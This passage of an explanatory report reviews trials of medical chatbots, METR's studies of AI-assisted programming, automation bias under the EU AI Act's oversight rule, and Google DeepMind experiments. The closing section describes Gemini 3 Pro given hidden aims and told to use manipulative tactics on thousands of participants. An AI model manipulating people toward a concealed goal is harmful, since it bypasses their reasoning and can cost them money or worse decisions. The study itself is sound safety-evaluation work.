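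Outsiders cannot check most of these figures because the companies hold the conversations and decide which results to publish. Both companies have released their classifier instructions, so another developer could count the same things in its own product. But nobody outside OpenAI can find out how many of the 560,000 flags were mistaken. Even Anthropic could study trends only in rated conversations, because it keeps ordinary ones for a limited time. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients and include their chat logs. With the patients' consent, such a study could compare what a chatbot wrote with what a clinician saw in the following weeks, which neither a hospital nor a chatbot company can do with its own records.

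## Patients and programmers: when users and benchmarks both misjudge the result

Chat records don't show whether a chatbot's user went on to make a better decision or finish a job sooner. Two randomised trials measured such outcomes. In one, members of the British public used chatbots to work out what a set of symptoms meant. They did worse than people who looked things up in their usual way, although the same models nearly always found the answer when tested alone. In the other, experienced programmers believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, but it had made them slower. Both trials used models that are now old, and the programmers' tools have improved a lot since.

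### A medical trial with 1,298 people

In the medical trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill and has to decide whether and where to get help. The doctors revised each one until they agreed on the best of five options, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

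The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the web. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant considered up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions behind that choice, which gave 600 answers per group.

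| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People who used these chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, then about 47% of the control group did.

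Chatbot users and the control group did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Across all groups, 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The level-of-care result matters more for safety than the one about identifying conditions, because a patient who goes to hospital without knowing the name of their illness will still get treated.

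The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and the people using them. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, even if it also named wrong ones, so a model that lists many possibilities has an advantage over a person who names one or two.

### Where the information went missing

Out of every 100 cases, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 when given the full written scenario, but in only about 69 when a participant described it to them. At most about 34 participants then named a relevant condition in their own answer. So about 26 correct answers were lost before the model could give them, and at least about 35 more between the model's reply and the participant's decision.

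Part of the problem was that users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Users added more later in just 7 of those. One person with a gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In another scenario, about bleeding around the brain, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one of the two had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about. The researchers nevertheless present the different advice as an example of the model's inconsistency.

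Participants also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they did little better than picking at random.

A test of the model alone doesn't measure how well patients describe their symptoms or use the answer. Whoever writes the test question has already decided which symptoms matter and described them clearly, and the test ends when the model answers. In a clinic, the doctor asks questions to draw out the patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing step the "preformulation gap" and cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients to show why it matters. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one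 they finally accepted.

Medical training does not necessarily solve the problem of using a model's answer. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better on diagnosis than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI did better alone. (Following wrong advice is the opposite mistake, and researchers measure it separately.)

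### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers commonly test models' medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that the models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

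Simulated patients hold a conversation with the model, as real patients do, but their results differed from those of real people. The team had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, and it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real participants.

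Other safety tests that simulate users, including OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance, may have the same problem. More realistic simulations may do better, but a developer would need data from real people to check them.

Even in tests without users, the question format can change the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared exam-style questions with messages written as a patient might write them, using newer models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The format affected how often the models appeared to misjudge the urgency of a case.

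The participants' opinions were also a poor guide to how well they had done. People who had used GPT-4o were worse than the control group at identifying conditions, but they were about as confident in their choice of care and more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. The comparison of recommendations is imperfect because the control group had not used a chatbot in the trial and was judging from general impressions. Still, a company that relied on recommendations would have concluded that GPT-4o was helping.

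The trial took place in autumn 2024. Today's models are far more capable, but the trial cannot show whether their users do better. More medical knowledge alone would probably not help much, because the older models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. A model that asks about missing symptoms and gives one clear recommendation could help a great deal, but a new trial would have to show that people with such a model make better decisions than people without it.

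### Programmers who felt faster

Programmers should find it easier to notice whether AI helps them, since they are experts in their own work and can see whether the code runs. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in the first half of 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

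The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to be done with AI allowed or forbidden. Because they had already listed the tasks, the developers couldn't choose different work once they knew AI was available. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

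The table shows the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured time is 102 to 139 minutes. Because there were only 16 developers, this is modest evidence that AI slowed them down, but it is strong evidence that AI did not save them 20% of their time.

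The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They misjudged the effect of AI, which is harder to judge because nobody does the same task both with and without it. The trial also relied on developers to record their own hours, but recording how long a task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken otherwise, and random assignment meant the trial didn't need that estimate.

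Screen recordings suggest why AI might have felt helpful. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output or doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort. An easier task may feel shorter even when it takes longer, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

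The researchers examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found support for five. Two of the five were that the developers already knew their projects deeply and that the AI was unreliable. The developers accepted less than 44% of its suggestions. A programmer starting a small new project, or working on unfamiliar code, might have gained a lot from the same tools.

### Developers who would not work without AI

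METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many programmers were using agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Tasks took the new developers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the estimate for the returning developers was far from the 19% slowdown in the original trial.

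METR considers these numbers unreliable because more and more developers did not want to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

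A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. Using AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the total for the remaining eight falls from 16 hours to 14, and the measured saving is only 12.5%. If the developer withholds all four, the measured saving is zero.

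Another problem was that one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers also found it hard to record their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. That is plausible, but it assumes that developers knew which tasks AI would speed up. There is some reason to doubt this, because developers in the first trial also expected AI to save them time, and went on believing that it had. Reluctance to give up a tool suggests that people value it, perhaps because it makes work more pleasant, but it does not show how much time they save.

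### Estimates for current tools

METR's newest experiment, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by not asking anyone to work without AI. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. With only one task, participants could not hold any back. But the result covers only that task, and because the pilot compared two models, it doesn't show how much faster people work with either one than by hand.

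Self-reported gains are larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When it asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Both could be accurate, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset, where the time saved isn't worth much.

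Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Company records suggest that much of the extra code doesn't turn into finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from about 700 firms up to March 2026 to compare those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of code for review. The number of completed jobs did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Colleagues had to check the additional code,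 and reviews took longer and led to more revisions. Because firms chose whether to adopt AI, the study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial, but it measures completed jobs, which are closer to what firms want.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a similar pattern in monitoring data from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review times, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than the gains.

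Larger estimates come from AI companies themselves, where people use the strongest models. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to estimate what this implies for research. If β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and M is the increase in code, their output rises by a factor of

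M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

when coding took up half of their time and AI does not help with the rest. The answer depends on whether a line of code is still worth as much as before. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with the most important code, Kwa gets a factor of about 2. Kwa's own best guess is 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

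METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

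The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor description of programming today. AI very probably speeds up many programmers now, some of them by a lot, but estimates disagree about how much useful work results. Benchmark results do not resolve this disagreement either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

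### What to measure before a release

Bean and colleagues recommend that developers and regulators test medical chatbots with real users before public release. Such tests need not be expensive. The researchers paid participants £2.25 each, roughly £3,000 in total, and collected the data in under eight weeks. The doctors' time and the software will have cost more, but a large AI company could easily afford to run a similar study for every major model.

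Tests of the model alone are still worth running first, because they are cheap and a model that gives bad advice by itself is unlikely to help patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* proposes that these tests also check whether the model asks about important symptoms before it answers. A model that passes could then go to a trial with scenarios and a control group, and after that to more realistic trials with patients. Such trials should count people who underestimate the urgency of a case separately from those who overestimate it, because underestimating it can be fatal, while overestimating it mostly wastes a doctor's time.

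The company also has to decide in advance which result would stop the release. Bean and colleagues concluded that none of the three models they tested was ready for direct patient care. That conclusion is reasonable for a product sold as a medical assistant, which ought to beat a search engine. It is a weaker reason to stop a general chatbot from answering health questions, because people who used the chatbots chose the right level of care about as often as people who didn't.

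Academic trials will usually come too late for this decision. The study appeared in 2026, more than a year after its participants used GPT-4o, and OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT the same year. Developers need to run the trial before launch, while they can still change the model.

Companies should evaluate programming tools by measuring how long it takes to finish a job, including review, and whether the software works afterwards. Satisfaction scores and lines of code would both have favoured AI in the 2025 trial. Now that few programmers will work without AI, a practical way to compare versions is to give people either the new model or the old one for the same task, as METR did in its pilot.

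These measurements also matter for decisions about much larger risks. AI companies try to judge how much their models are speeding up AI research, because rapid acceleration could leave too little time to make the next models safe. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a survey about its models, but a review by METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because few people answered it and partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately. A company may impose safeguards earlier than it needs to if staff overestimate their gains, or miss the point at which its own rules require stronger ones if they underestimate them. METR suggests asking about the value of the work instead of its speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more accurately than the people using the tools.

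## Following AI advice, and the European rule on human oversight

In the British medical trial, people often failed to use a correct answer that a chatbot had given them. The European Union's AI Act addresses the opposite mistake, relying too much on a machine's output. It requires that people who oversee certain AI systems be able to stay aware of this tendency, called automation bias. The rule is based on the assumptions that overseers mostly err by trusting the machine too much and that being aware of this helps them. Experiments only partly support the first assumption, since people ignore good advice as well as follow bad advice. There is little support for the second. When the European Commission's own researchers told professionals that an AI could lead them to discriminate, the professionals followed it as often as a fair one.

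### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers (the companies that develop these systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the system, known as automation bias.

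These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for those uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national enforcement bodies.

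Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool for private employers that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that employees understand it well enough.

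In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the duty falls on the provider, while the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many causes of over-reliance, such as tiredness, workload and poor training. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't mention automation bias. A provider might also decide that a paragraph of warning in the manual is enough.

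### People who stopped trusting a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) presents the best-known evidence that people trust machines too little. In its first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how real past students had ranked among their classmates, from the 1st percentile to the 99th. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

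Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Others saw 15 of the model's forecasts, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus paid $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

In this task, the model predicted the students' actual results better than people did, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.16. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This was true even of people who had just seen it outperform them. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less willing to rely on their own forecasts.

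Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. They found it again when people chose between the model and a stranger, and when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. In the ranking task, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

The size of the model's errors makes this reaction easier to understand. In the first study's practice round, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average, while participants missed by 27. Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves. People who watch a model miss by that much may well decide it is useless, without giving enough weight to their own larger errors.

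### People who preferred an algorithm's advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and could then change their guess. The researchers told some participants that this was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, and the man weighed 164 pounds.

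The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes to 153 has moved halfway to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. The table gives the average weights for three tasks in which the advice was identical and only its label differed.

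| Task | Participants | Advice labelled as an algorithm's | Advice labelled as people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' places in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In a later experiment, 39 of 52 people who could choose their adviser picked an algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction task, and the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

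### Why both findings can be true

The participants in these advice experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake. The control group in the business school study had not seen any mistakes either, and they chose the model more often than their own forecasts. People therefore seem to start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and lose it quickly when they see errors.

The preference for algorithms was weaker when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own than when they chose between an algorithm's estimate and a stranger's. Professionals who regularly make forecasts also relied less on algorithmic advice than ordinary people did, and this made them less accurate.

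An overseer under Article 14 will often be a professional who has an opinion about the case and has seen the system fail. People trusted algorithms least under those conditions, but the law's only warning is against trusting them too much. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have deliberately chosen to tolerate human error as long as humans make the decisions. If so, some of the harm falls on the people being judged, such as an applicant whom the AI rightly recommended but a suspicious recruiter turned down.

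Automation bias is still well documented in aviation, and psychologists explain it mainly as a failure of attention. A volunteer who makes ten forecasts for a bonus has more reason to pay attention than a caseworker who has to approve 200 files by the end of the day.

### Measuring both kinds of mistake

Weight of advice measures how far people moved towards the advice, but not whether they should have. Moving further towards 163 pounds was a good idea because the advice was almost perfect. If the advice had been 220 pounds, the same weight of 0.45 would have made most guesses worse.

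For decisions with a right answer, researchers can ask people for a first answer, show them the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. They can then measure the share of wrong first answers that people correct after receiving correct advice, and the share of right first answers that people keep after receiving wrong advice. A low first share means under-reliance, and a low second share means over-reliance.

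Two hypothetical teams each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI. Both teams and the AI are each right 70% of the time on their own, and nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| Cases | Right in the end, trusting team | Right in the end, sceptical team |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in which the first answer and the advice are right | 50 | 50 |
| 20 in which only the advice is right | 18 | 6 |
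| 20 in which only the first answer is right | 6 | 18 |
| 10 in which both are wrong | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | 74 | 74 |

The trusting team corrects 90% of its wrong answers when the advice is right, but keeps only 30% of its right answers when the advice is wrong. The sceptical team corrects 30% and keeps 90%. Both teams end up 74% accurate, which is slightly better than the AI or the people alone. They would reach 90%, well above that, if they always knew which answer to trust.

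The teams differ greatly, however, as safeguards against the AI's mistakes. The AI makes 30 mistakes. The trusting team stops 6 of them and the sceptical team stops 18, but the sceptical team also rejects 14 pieces of good advice, compared with 2 for the trusting team. A warning about automation bias might help the trusting team, but it would probably make the sceptical team reject even more good advice. An employer can't know which warning its staff need until it has measured both the share of mistakes they stop and the share of good advice they reject.

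Laboratory results may not carry over to offices. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices, and 20 had people decide in separate steps. At work, the AI's recommendation is often on the screen from the start, so the overseer may never form an independent first answer.

### Explanations, forced thinking and expressions of doubt

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that when an AI explained its reasoning, people were more likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. In the example above, explanations would move a team towards the trusting column without making it any better at telling good advice from bad.

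Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried several ways of doing this, such as asking people to make their own decision first or making them wait for the AI's decision. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

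Language models can also express doubt in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and were more accurate. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This approach depends on the model hedging the answers that are more likely to be wrong, because hedging every answer doesn't help people choose which ones to check.

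In a later experiment with language models, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also found that explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. People can check a source or a contradiction, but a fluent explanation may just make the answer sound better.

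Training does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had all received training in AI. Doctors given chatbot advice containing deliberate errors made markedly less accurate diagnoses than those given the advice without errors. Part of that gap comes from the help the second group got from good advice, since neither group worked without AI. Still, doctors who knew about the risk did not catch enough of the errors to prevent the drop.

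Across the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to improve reliance had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Given these mixed results, a regulator has good reason to ask for evidence that the chosen remedy works where people will use it, rather than prescribe one remedy for every system.

### The Commission's experiment on discrimination

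The most direct test of the idea behind Article 14 comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals recruited in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times in a row.

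The applicants were real people. Earlier that year, 528 members of the public had added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score. They earned more if the person they picked had done more sums or repaid more money.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic.

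Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals followed the fair AI and the discriminatory "generic" AI equally often, 55% of the time. This is low, because choosing by coin toss would match the AI's advice about half the time. But even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

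Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That describes the average well, since most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, whether or not it was fair. For human oversight as a safeguard, though, it matters more that they didn't distinguish between the fair AI and the generic one. They ignored much of the fair AI's advice and let some of the generic AI's discrimination through, so the problem was partly too little trust and partly too much.

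Lack of awareness may not have been the main problem either. Some participants may have understood the warning and followed the AI anyway. The experiment rewarded the professionals for picking productive applicants and reliable borrowers, and did not penalize them for discriminating. The generic AI was also the more accurate of the two on the data used to build it, at about 91% compared with 85%. The 13 participants interviewed later put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

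The stakes were only a few euros, and recruiters usually know much more about an applicant than six characteristics. Evidence closer to real hiring is hard to find. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study AI in recruitment, write that few experiments have compared the fairness of decisions made by people, AI, and both together.

### What a regulator could require

The evidence supports human oversight as a safeguard only where someone has measured that the overseers catch the errors that matter. Some overseers probably do, but others may override the AI system in the wrong cases, and a weak overseer can be worse than none if everyone else becomes less careful. *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article, suggests that people may be more willing to trust an AI system if they believe a human is checking it, so public acceptance is not evidence that the oversight works.

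Awareness is also hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one bad decision can't show that an overseer suffers from automation bias, because anyone can make a mistake. Proving bias usually requires many decisions and agreement on the right answer, and that agreement may be missing. For example, if a recruiter invites four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. That is below the 80% minimum in a common rule of thumb, but a court could still find the selection lawful.

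While the Act was still a draft, Walter (2023) proposed a simpler principle in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, which was that human oversight should be tested and not relied on if it fails to prevent harm. Laux and Ruschemeier also think that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system.

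The deployer could run a cheaper version by mixing invented cases into the normal workload, some with wrong recommendations and some with right ones, and recording what the overseers do. Airports already test their security staff this way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage. The right recommendations are essential, because otherwise a team could pass by rejecting everything. Since the applicants are invented, no real person loses a job or a loan because of the test.

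Testing overseers on more cases gives a more precise estimate of the share of errors they catch. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to 53–67%. A small employer could not run 200 cases, but a provider could spread them across many customers, with each customer running a few to check whether its own staff are far below the average.

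Regulators could ask for the two shares from these tests, along with the results for the AI alone and for people alone. For a system that screens job applicants, they could also require regular checks of who is being selected, since the harm in the Commission's experiment showed up only in the pattern of choices. Where a test shows that overseers miss too many errors, the deployer could give them fewer cases per hour, hide the recommendation until they have recorded their own view, or change what it rewards them for. If none of that helps, the deployer should use the system for that decision only if it is safe without overseers.

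Article 14 already requires more than awareness when an AI system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face. The deployer may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although there are exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. If each checker catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16%. But if both see the same blurred photograph next to the same high confidence score, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second check will add much less. A regulator would still need test results to know how much protection the rule provides.

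The postponement to December 2027 leaves time to write such tests into the technical standards, which are late anyway.

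## Manipulation experiments inside Google DeepMind's safety framework

In the Commission's experiment on discrimination, the AI recommended an applicant without arguing for its choice. A chatbot can also argue for what it recommends, and whoever writes its instructions can give it an aim that the user doesn't know about. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, had its Gemini 3 Pro model talk to thousands of people while pursuing a hidden aim, and counted how many changed their minds or gave up money. The company uses such experiments when deciding whether to release a model.

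The model was much more persuasive than written arguments when the topic was investments, somewhat more persuasive on politics and barely more persuasive on health. When the researchers told it to manipulate people, it used manipulative tactics far more often, but this persuaded hardly any more people on political questions.

### One-sided cards and two versions of a chatbot

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three countries (the UK, the US and India) and three topics (public policy, finance and health). The researchers define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts, whereas rational persuasion offers evidence that the person can weigh. They measured attempts and success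 separately because an attempt at manipulation wrongs someone even if it fails, and a successful one may also leave them with a worse decision.

Participants, recruited through online platforms for paid tasks, first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between two fictitious funds, one stable and one risky. In the health studies, they chose between two fictitious food supplements.

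The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first read cards that favoured one side. The second chatted for at least five rounds with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of promoting one option but was instructed not to deceive anyone or make up information. The third chatted with the same model, which also had a covert goal but was instructed to use specific manipulative tactics.

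So everyone got a one-sided case. The comparison shows what a conversation with a model adds to one-sided reading, but not how the model compares with balanced information or no information.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again. Those who had started neutral or on the promoted side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Those who had started on the other side counted as "switched" if they crossed the midpoint.

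Participants also made a decision that they believed would affect their pay. In the policy studies, they could donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group that shared their final view. In finance, they could keep an extra dollar or stake it on the allocation they had chosen. In health, they could give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply of their preferred supplement. The campaign groups didn't exist either, and the researchers explained the deception at the end.

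### Results by topic

The table gives the share of people in each condition who showed each outcome, and the odds ratios compared with the cards. An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with the model.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio, covert goal | Odds ratio, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 | 1.46 |
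| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (n.s.) | 1.25 (n.s.) |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 | 4.76 |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 | 3.44 |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 | 1.04 (n.s.) |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 (n.s.) | 1.42 |
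| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 (n.s.) | 1.16 (n.s.) |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

The model changed people's opinions more than it changed what they did with their money. It significantly affected the money decision only in finance. It also made people more willing to sign a petition on the policy they had discussed, which cost them nothing (about 40% signed, compared with 34% of those who read the cards).

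In one health comparison, people who talked to the version of the model with only a covert goal were less likely to strengthen their preference than people who read the cards (odds ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Consistent with this, participants rated this version's knowledge 2.8 on a five-point scale in the health studies, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive. The preference result was only just significant after correction for the number of tests, so chance may also have contributed.

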